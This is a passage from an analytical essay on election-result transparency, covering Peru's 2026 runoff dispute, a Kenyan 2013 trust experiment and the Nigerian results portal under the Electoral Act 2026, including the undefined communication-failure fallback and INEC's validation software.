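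A Michigan court dismissed the case, but President Trump and his supporters had already cited the report widely. Few people could have judged which of the two experts was right on the technical points. Anyone could understand the hand count, the kind of evidence the German court had in mind, but people had to hear about it and be willing to believe it.

### Peru's published forms and the 2026 runoff

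Peru's presidential runoff of 7 June 2026 did not end quietly, which suggests that open evidence is not enough to make losers accept a result. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Peru 2026 Final Report* (2026) describes a website that showed the results for each polling station, an image of each results form and a timeline of when staff had scanned it, typed it in and added it to the total. Parties and observers could download the data and analyse it themselves. Before the runoff they could also review the source code and watch two nationwide tests.

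Peru used AI to help digitise the forms, as Honduras had done with much worse results. In the first round, on 12 April, the new system became overloaded while processing figures and images at once. The election office fixed this and processed about three-quarters of the runoff forms by midnight on election day.

The conservative Keiko Fujimori beat the left-wing Roberto Sánchez by 50.135% to 49.865%. The margin was too small for an independent quick count to identify the winner. The final result took more than three weeks because forms had to come from remote regions and abroad, and officials had to resolve inconsistencies on 1,662 of them. Two days after the vote, both candidates said they would wait for the final result, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Competitive run-off and polarising campaign culminate in technical tie* (2026).

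Sánchez changed his position after losing the lead. On 23 June he alleged "fraud in progress", called a protest and said he would not recognise a Fujimori government (MercoPress, *Peru's Sánchez alleges fraud and says he won't recognize a Fujimori government*, 2026). He wanted the authorities to annul the more than 300,000 overseas ballots, without which he would have been ahead.

Sánchez's complaint concerned a real change in procedure. In the first round, consulates scanned their results forms before sending the paper to Peru. The foreign ministry asked to drop the scanning because its staff had struggled with the tool, and the election office agreed in a resolution of 29 May, nine days before the runoff. Sánchez argued that this broke the chain of custody and made it possible to manipulate the votes, but he offered conjecture instead of solid proof, according to Crónica Viva's *Sánchez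 denuncia “fraude en desarrollo” y no reconocerá un eventual gobierno fujimorista* (2026).

The change did weaken verifiability. Forms were imaged on arrival in Lima rather than at the consulate before they left, so a party that suspected they had been altered in transit had to rely on copies held by its own agents.

But the fraud would have had to be large. Fujimori led by 42,097 votes on 23 June, according to Gestión's *Fujimori logra la ventaja suficiente sobre Sánchez para ser la próxima presidenta* (2026). Switching a ballot from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so someone would have had to switch about 21,000 overseas ballots, or roughly 7% of them. They would also have had to do it without any party agent producing a form that did not match. Sánchez's party could have looked for such forms. It could also have objected when the election office announced the change,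 before anyone knew whom the overseas vote would favour.

Peru's system was less open in other respects. After the first round, officials resolved 96% of the inconsistent forms across all contests by comparing copies in a procedure closed to the public. To challenge a result, a party had to record its complaint on the results form on election day, justify it in writing within three days and pay a non-refundable fee of 1,350 soles (about €343) for each case. Sánchez's party asked the electoral juries to annul 1,751 polling stations in Lima and several abroad. The juries dismissed these requests because the party had missed the deadline and not paid the fees. If each station counted as a separate case, the fees for Lima alone would have been about €600,000.

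The EU Election Observation Mission thought the late and poorly prepared petitions amounted to an abuse of the dispute system. That view is reasonable in this case, because the party had shown no evidence of fraud. But a party that found tampering on overseas forms a week after the vote would apparently have faced the same deadline, and its evidence could have come too late, as in Honduras.

Former presidential candidates and newly elected members of Congress criticised Sánchez, and the Peruvian observer group Transparencia rejected the fraud allegations (Rivera, 2026, *Roberto Sánchez y el fuerte rechazo que genera su actitud antidemocrática*). The EU observers said they had found no sign of intentional manipulation at any stage.

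The electoral authorities proclaimed Fujimori president-elect on 3 July. Three days later, Sánchez and two allied parties acknowledged the proclamation but said they would keep denouncing irregularities, according to CR Hoy's *Excandidato peruano acepta proclamación de Fujimori, pero insiste en cuestionar el proceso* (2026). They planned to oppose Fujimori in Congress. Sánchez had also taken his complaint to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, so he still had a legal way to object.

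He had therefore dropped his refusal to recognise the winner within two weeks of announcing it. Like Gore, he accepted the outcome as politically settled without agreeing that the count was right or changing his opinion of the process.

Distrust was widespread before the runoff. In a June 2025 poll, 73% of Peruvians said they did not trust the election administration, and late delivery of voting materials in Lima on 12 April had made matters worse. Rafael López-Aliaga, who missed the runoff by 21,209 votes, spent weeks alleging fraud and asked the authorities to annul thousands of rural polling stations where he had done badly. Sánchez, who had beaten him to second place, later made a similar request about voters abroad. Both men wanted to exclude groups of voters who had mostly supported someone else, not to have the forms checked better, so publishing the forms could not resolve their complaints.

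## Promised transparency and manual fallback in Nigeria

People judge a count partly by what officials told them to expect. Four days without forms online seems normal if the election commission has always collected its forms by road and taken that long to announce a result, but suspicious if it promised to post every form the same night. Kenya's public website of forms seems to have helped in 2022, but a commission that promises such a website and doesn't deliver it may lose more trust than one that promised nothing. An experiment during Kenya's 2013 election offers some evidence of how this happens.

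### Text messages before a failed count

Kenya replaced its election commission after the disputed 2007 vote, and the new commission ran its first general election in March 2013. It bought fingerprint readers to identify voters and a system to show each polling station's results online in real time. It also worked with three economists on a text-message campaign to build confidence, because it expected a dispute if people thought the vote was unfair. Marx, Pons and Suri (2017) report the outcome in *Voter Mobilization and Trust in Electoral Institutions*.

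The economists randomly assigned 12,160 polling stations to four groups. Voters in one group received no messages from the campaign. In the other three, those who had given the commission a number with the country's main phone company received one message a day for six days:

- reminders that voting was a duty;
- descriptions of the offices that voters would fill;
- statements about the commission's neutrality and its commitment to free and fair elections.

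The commission sent 11 million messages to nearly two million people, but its equipment then failed. European Union observers found that fingerprint readers were broken or unused in about half the polling stations they visited. The transmission system delivered slightly less than half of the results, and those arrived late. A programming error multiplied the number of rejected votes by eight. Uhuru Kenyatta won with 50.07%, just enough to avoid a run-off against Raila Odinga, and the Supreme Court rejected Odinga's petition.

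About eight months later the researchers interviewed 7,400 people by phone, roughly half of those they had tried to reach. The table shows the effect at polling stations where the commission messaged every number on its list.

| | Without the messages | Change with the messages |
|---|---|---|
| Official turnout | 87.7% | +0.3 points |
| Trusted the election commission | 80.0% | −3.7 points |
| Thought the election fair and transparent | 71.5% | −2.1 points |
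| Very satisfied with Kenyan democracy | 32.0% | −2.6 points |

The messages slightly raised turnout but lowered trust in the commission that sent them. The fall in trust is the best supported of the three survey results, since the other two could be due to chance given the number of questions the researchers tested.

The messages had a worse effect on the losing side, although both sides received the same messages and experienced the same breakdown. The researchers thought it too sensitive to ask people how they had voted, so they used ethnic group as a rough guide. The messages' effect on trust in the commission was 6.7 points worse among groups allied with Odinga, who lost, than among groups allied with Kenyatta. For the belief that the election was fair, the gap was 7.6 points.

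### Why showing competence can backfire

One explanation is that the messages raised expectations that the election did not meet. Marx and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they prefer another explanation. A commission that can text two million people appears to have money and skill, so incompetence is a less convincing excuse when its equipment fails.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that the commission is dishonest. A dishonest commission would have a breakdown 80% of the time, as would an honest but incompetent one, while an honest and competent one would have a breakdown only 20% of the time. The voter's suspicion after a breakdown then depends on how competent the commission had seemed.

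| Chance that an honest commission is competent, in the voter's view | Chance of a breakdown if the commission is honest | Suspicion of dishonesty after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 26% | 43% |

The voter has seen the same breakdown in both rows and started with the same doubts.

The differences between the three kinds of message fit this account, though weakly. Trust fell by 4.2 points among people the commission had simply urged to vote, and by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points among those who received messages stressing its fairness. Perhaps the fairness messages gave people some reason to think the commission honest as well as capable. But the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the researchers built their model after seeing the results. There is stronger evidence that the fall in trust did not come from new voters seeing the chaos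 for themselves, because trust fell about as much among people who had voted in earlier elections and would have voted anyway.

None of the messages promised to publish results by a certain time. If the researchers are right, though, such a promise is riskier than a reminder to vote, because it advertises the commission's competence and gives people a specific commitment to check.

### Nigeria's results portal in 2023

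Before the presidential election of 25 February 2023, Nigeria's electoral commission, INEC, promised to publish an image of the results form from each polling station on its INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV). Its *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections, 2022* included a clause on transmitting results electronically and uploading them to the portal.

The presiding officer would photograph the form with the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS), a handheld device that also checks voters' fingerprints and faces, and deliver the paper original by hand. INEC told collation officers to compare the image with the paper form at each level up to the declaration. The portal was therefore meant to help officials check the count as well as show the forms to the public.

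The presidential results did not reach the portal in real time. According to DW's *Nigerian lawmakers approve real-time online election results* (2026), only about 10% of constituencies, mostly in larger and wealthier towns, delivered results promptly. INEC declared Bola Tinubu the winner, and the losing candidates went to court.

allAfrica's *INEC to Deploy Electronic Checks to Prevent Result Manipulation* (2026) reports that INEC now attributes the failure partly to the volume of data that a presidential election generates. That is plausible, since Honduras's servers also received more forms than they could process. But the article also reports that the lawyer Inibehe Effiong, at a public discussion in November 2026, called the explanation unsatisfactory and complained that INEC had taken too long to address people's concerns after the vote. In the Arizona experiment, an explanation recovered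 much of the lost trust when people heard it before they learned of a delay, whereas INEC was still explaining its failure more than three years after the vote.

### A lawful result that losers doubted

The courts upheld Tinubu's victory. They held repeatedly that only a breach of the Electoral Act itself could nullify an election, according to *Electronic Transmission of Results In Nigeria* (2026), a briefing by the Nigerian policy group PLAC. The 2022 Act required presiding officers to transfer results in whatever manner INEC prescribed and did not cover what should happen if electronic transmission failed. The duty to upload appeared only in INEC's regulations and guidelines, so failing to upload could not by itself invalidate the result.

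There are reasonable arguments for this approach. If an election were void whenever the electoral commission breached its own guidelines, the commission could cancel a result it disliked by writing a demanding rule and then breaking it. A missing image also does not change the votes recorded on the paper form.

The judges were deciding whether the election was legally valid, but the losers also wanted to know whether the count was right. INEC had promised them the images as a way to find out. PLAC's *Electronic Transmission of Result* (2026) notes that officials' public assurances had no value as evidence in court, and that INEC had promised voters more than it was prepared to defend in law. Because of the promise, voters held the count to a higher standard than the judges did.

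Kenya's 2017 ruling went the other way, but there the transmission system was part of the law itself and the commission had withheld evidence.

The courts upheld the 2023 election result, but this did little to restore INEC's reputation or the result's perceived legitimacy. INEC (2026) reports that its present chairman, Joash Amupitan, who took office in October 2025, said in London in November 2026 that the election had caused "damage so large that the Commission has not yet fully recovered from it".

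### How the paper form came back

After 2023, reformers wanted parliament to make the upload a legal duty. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring officers to transmit results to IReV immediately after the count. On 4 February 2026 the Senate rejected the requirement and kept the 2022 wording. Protests followed, and the head of the largest trade union federation threatened mass action or a boycott of the election.

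The Senate reversed itself in an emergency session on 10 February and accepted electronic transmission, with the paper form as a fallback if the internet failed. Protesters objected to the fallback, so senators reconsidered it on 17 February but kept it by 55 votes to 15. The House dropped its own version and adopted the Senate's the same day. Tinubu, who is expected to seek a second term, signed the Electoral Act 2026 the next day, according to allAfrica's *Tinubu Signs Electoral Act Amendment Bill 2026 Into Law* (2026).

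Under section 60(3), the presiding officer must send the polling station's result to IReV after completing the paper form. If a "communication failure" prevents this, the signed paper form becomes the primary source for collation and declaration. An officer who wilfully frustrates transmission faces six months in prison, a fine of 500,000 naira, or both.

Nigerian newspapers described transmission under the new law as optional. In *The Electoral Act 2026*, a legal analysis, Okeke calls it mandatory with an exception, which is closer to the text. Whether it is mandatory in practice depends on how easily an official can use the exception. Okeke also says that election tribunals must now accept data from the portal as evidence.

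#### The argument for a fallback

Nigeria has about 176,000 polling stations. Internet connections are patchy in rural areas, and armed groups operate in several states. Tinubu argued that the country should first ask whether its broadband could support real-time transmission, and that relying on the paper form would avoid glitches and hacking.

Poor network coverage is a strong argument for a manual fallback. Without one, voters in places with no signal could lose their votes, as Justice Ndung'u feared in Kenya. A party could also jam the network in its rival's strongholds to keep those results out of the total.

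The argument about hacking is weaker, because if an intruder changed an image on the portal, it would conflict with the signed paper and the party agents' copies. The risk of hacking is a good reason not to let the portal override the paper automatically, but it does not justify keeping the image off the portal.

#### The argument against this one

Many critics objected more to the trigger for the fallback than to the paper form. The Guardian Nigeria's *2027 credibility battle shifts to INEC as Tinubu signs amended Electoral Act* (2026) reports that a campaign group called the exception an "escape clause" and that a civic advocate, Akindeji Aromaye, asked who would certify a failure. A legal commentary in Vanguard accepts that a fallback is necessary but also objects to the lack of a definition of what counts as a failure.

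The Act does not define a communication failure. Okeke asks whether the term covers only a complete lack of network, or also a weak signal, an overloaded server, a broken device, human error or deliberate interference. INEC has said that overload contributed to the 2023 failure. If an overloaded server counts, a repeat of 2023 could move much of the country to paper, which the Act would now allow.

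An officer who claims a failure also does not have to record what happened, and nobody has to verify the claim. The criminal penalty deters little if prosecutors cannot tell a false claim from a true one. The opposition's suspicion was also partly about motive. Critics pointed out that a party that later merged into Tinubu's had campaigned for electronic voting while in opposition in 2013. Politicians on both sides may prefer whichever rule suits their current position, which is a reason to settle such rules long before an election.

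### Software that blocks bad entries

The presidential and National Assembly elections are due on 16 January 2027. INEC has added an electronic version of the results form to the BVAS device. The presiding officer photographs the paper form and types each party's votes into the device. The software checks these entries against the number of voters the device accredited and other information, and blocks the upload if the figures are inconsistent. The officer can then correct a genuine mistake and try again.

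This has two advantages over the system in Honduras. A person reads the handwriting, so the count does not depend on character recognition. The correction also happens at the polling station, where party agents can watch it, rather than weeks later in a distant centre.

But the software checks whether figures are consistent, not whether they are true. Suppose the device accredits 300 voters, and 180 vote for party A, 110 for party B and 10 spoil their ballots. If an officer swaps the two parties' votes, the total is still 300 and the figures are still consistent.

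| | Party A | Party B | Spoiled | Total | Fits 300 accredited voters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 180 | 110 | 10 | 300 | Yes |
| Votes swapped | 110 | 180 | 10 | 300 | Yes |
| Careless slip | 180 | 120 | 10 | 310 | No |

The software stops careless officers but not dishonest ones. Only someone who compares the image with the paper or an agent's copy would notice the swap.

Blocking uploads can also hide some of the forms that most need checking. Amupitan said in London that an inaccurate result would not reach the portal at all, so that citizens could trust whatever they saw there. But if the paper form itself contains an error that the officer cannot resolve, the public will not see that form. Zambia's similar safeguard caused this kind of trouble in 2016. INEC could keep both the safeguard and the evidence by publishing such forms with a warning. It is also unclear whether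 a blocked upload would count as a communication failure.

### The rehearsal of 28 November 2026

INEC tested the system in 17,676 polling stations, using dummy ballots and fictitious parties. Amupitan visited two schools in Jos and called the exercise very impressive. Itua (2026) wrote in the article *2027*, for The Sun Nigeria, that reporters across the country found the devices and the portal had largely worked. Turnout was poor in most states, and officials or materials arrived late in several. At one polling station in Kano, none of the 2,148 registered voters had voted by 10 a.m., and staff elsewhere in Kano State returned a device that kept showing a wrong-password error.

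The observer group Yiaga Africa was more worried. Eboesomi (2026) reports in *2027*, an article for Premium Times, that in some places the devices failed to scan and upload results forms despite repeated attempts. The same step went wrong in 2023.

The exercise was a useful test of the devices, but it tested the servers less fully because it covered only about a tenth of Nigeria's polling stations. On 16 January every station will send results for the president, the Senate and the House of Representatives. If the volume of data was the problem in 2023, the rehearsal did not recreate it. Still, INEC found faults seven weeks before the vote and has time to fix some of them, whereas Honduras had only three weeks after its own failed rehearsal.

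A website also published false results from the exercise, giving one real presidential candidate more than five million votes. INEC disowned the site, according to allAfrica's *INEC, APC Disown Platform Publishing Purported Mock Election Results* (2026). The figure was easy to recognize as false because it required an average of about 283 votes for that candidate at each participating polling station, and many stations were nearly empty. False figures in January will be plausible, and people will need the forms to identify them.

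INEC's publicity may add to the risk. Arise News' *INEC Assures Nigerians 2027 Elections Will Be Smooth, Hybrid Transmission Ensures Inclusivity* (2026) reports that Amupitan promised in early 2026 that the glitches of 2023 would not recur and that the election would be the best in Nigeria's history. If Marx and colleagues are right, a successful rehearsal and a confident promise will both make it harder to believe that another portal failure is innocent.

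### The levels that the public cannot see

In Nigeria, officials add up polling station results at ward, local government and state level before the national declaration. INEC's audit after 2023 traced the worst problems to collation centres, not to polling stations. Yet INEC will publish only the polling station forms. Its technology director, Lawrence Bayode, said on 17 November that it could not put the higher-level forms on the portal in time: "We have not built the system; we have not tested the system" (allAfrica, *Why We Can't Upload Ward, LG Results*, 2026).

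Rushing an untested system into a general election would be a mistake, as Pakistan found in 2018, and Bayode avoided a promise that INEC might not keep. But INEC had more than three years to prepare. An opposition coalition noted that INEC's budget included 1.2 billion naira for electronic results forms and results management, and warned that the decision could lead to violence (Alechenu, 2026, *2027*). On 2 December, civic groups repeated their request for the forms (Suleiman, 2026, *CSOs urge INEC to publish election results at all collation levels*).

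Outsiders can partly fill the gap. A party can add up the results in the polling station images and compare its ward total with the official one, if the images are complete and its agent at the ward centre has a copy of the collated form. Every missing image weakens this check, so frequent use of the paper fallback would do the most damage where INEC's own audit found the greatest risk.

### What a fallback needs if losers are to accept it

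Suppose a candidate loses narrowly and learns that officers at 5% of polling stations, or 8,800, reported a communication failure. Nigeria has 103.4 million registered voters, about 590 per station. At the 27% turnout of 2023, about 160 people would vote at each, so the stations without images would account for about 1.4 million votes.

Failures scattered at random, or matching gaps in mobile coverage, would be unlikely to favour anyone, but failures concentrated in the winner's strongholds would give the loser good reason to suspect the figures. The loser needs a way to tell which happened without trusting the officials who reported the failures. The table shows what that requires and whether the 2026 Act provides it.

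| What the loser needs to know | What the rule should require | Electoral Act 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which record governs | A law that settles this before the vote | Yes, where communication has failed |
| What counts as a failure | A definition that officials cannot stretch | No definition |
| Whether the failure really happened | A record made at the time, which someone other than the officer can check | No record or check required |
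| Whether anyone changed the paper afterwards | Signatures from rival parties before transmission | Largely, since agents sign the form first |
| When the image will appear | A deadline, including for late uploads | No deadline |
| Who has to prove the point in court | The side that relied on the fallback | The petitioner, under the usual rule |

The Act improves on 2022 in the first row, because voters and judges now have the same written rule for a communication failure. It is less clear about what happens when transmission works. TheNigeriaLawyer reports that Okoye, a former INEC commissioner, reads the Act as requiring two transmissions, one to the portal for the public and another to the collation system. However, INEC does not use the portal's results for collation.

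The second and third conditions would be easy to meet. INEC could define a failure as, say, ten unsuccessful attempts over two hours, and keep the device's log of those attempts. Party agents could sign a short statement, and the phone company could confirm whether the area had a signal. A published list of the affected stations would let anyone compare them with the coverage map. Outsiders would also need to trust the timestamps. Suleiman (2026) reports in *INEC pledges not to tamper with metadata of election results on IReV* that someone at a November meeting cited a review that had allegedly found results on the portal from before voting began, and that INEC pledged not to tamper with such data.

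The signatures in the fourth row protect only parties that have an agent at the station. A small Nigerian party will probably lack agents at some stations, as Kenya's opposition did in 2013.

A deadline matters because a lack of signal justifies uploading the form late but seldom justifies not uploading it at all. The officer can photograph the form in front of the agents and send the image later from somewhere with coverage. Under INEC's 2023 procedure, officers took the device to the ward collation centre anyway. Collation could then continue from paper while the public waited a day for the image. Under the current Act, an officer who uploads hours after the agents have gone home has complied. Okeke points out that the people who witnessed the count can no longer vouch for what the officer sent.

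The burden of proof may matter most in a close race. If the officer at a station kept no record, a losing candidate would have to prove that no genuine failure occurred there. Nigerian tribunals could shift the burden, as Kenyan and Malawian judges did. Okeke raises that possibility but finds no clear support for it in the Act.

Okeke and Aromaye both want INEC to fill the gaps with binding rules, which it could still do before 16 January. But the 2023 judgments did not treat a breach of INEC's rules as a ground for voiding an election, so losers could again find they had relied on a promise judges would not enforce. Judges could avoid this by using INEC's definition to interpret the words "communication failure" in the Act. An officer who skipped the upload without meeting that definition would then have broken the Act itself.
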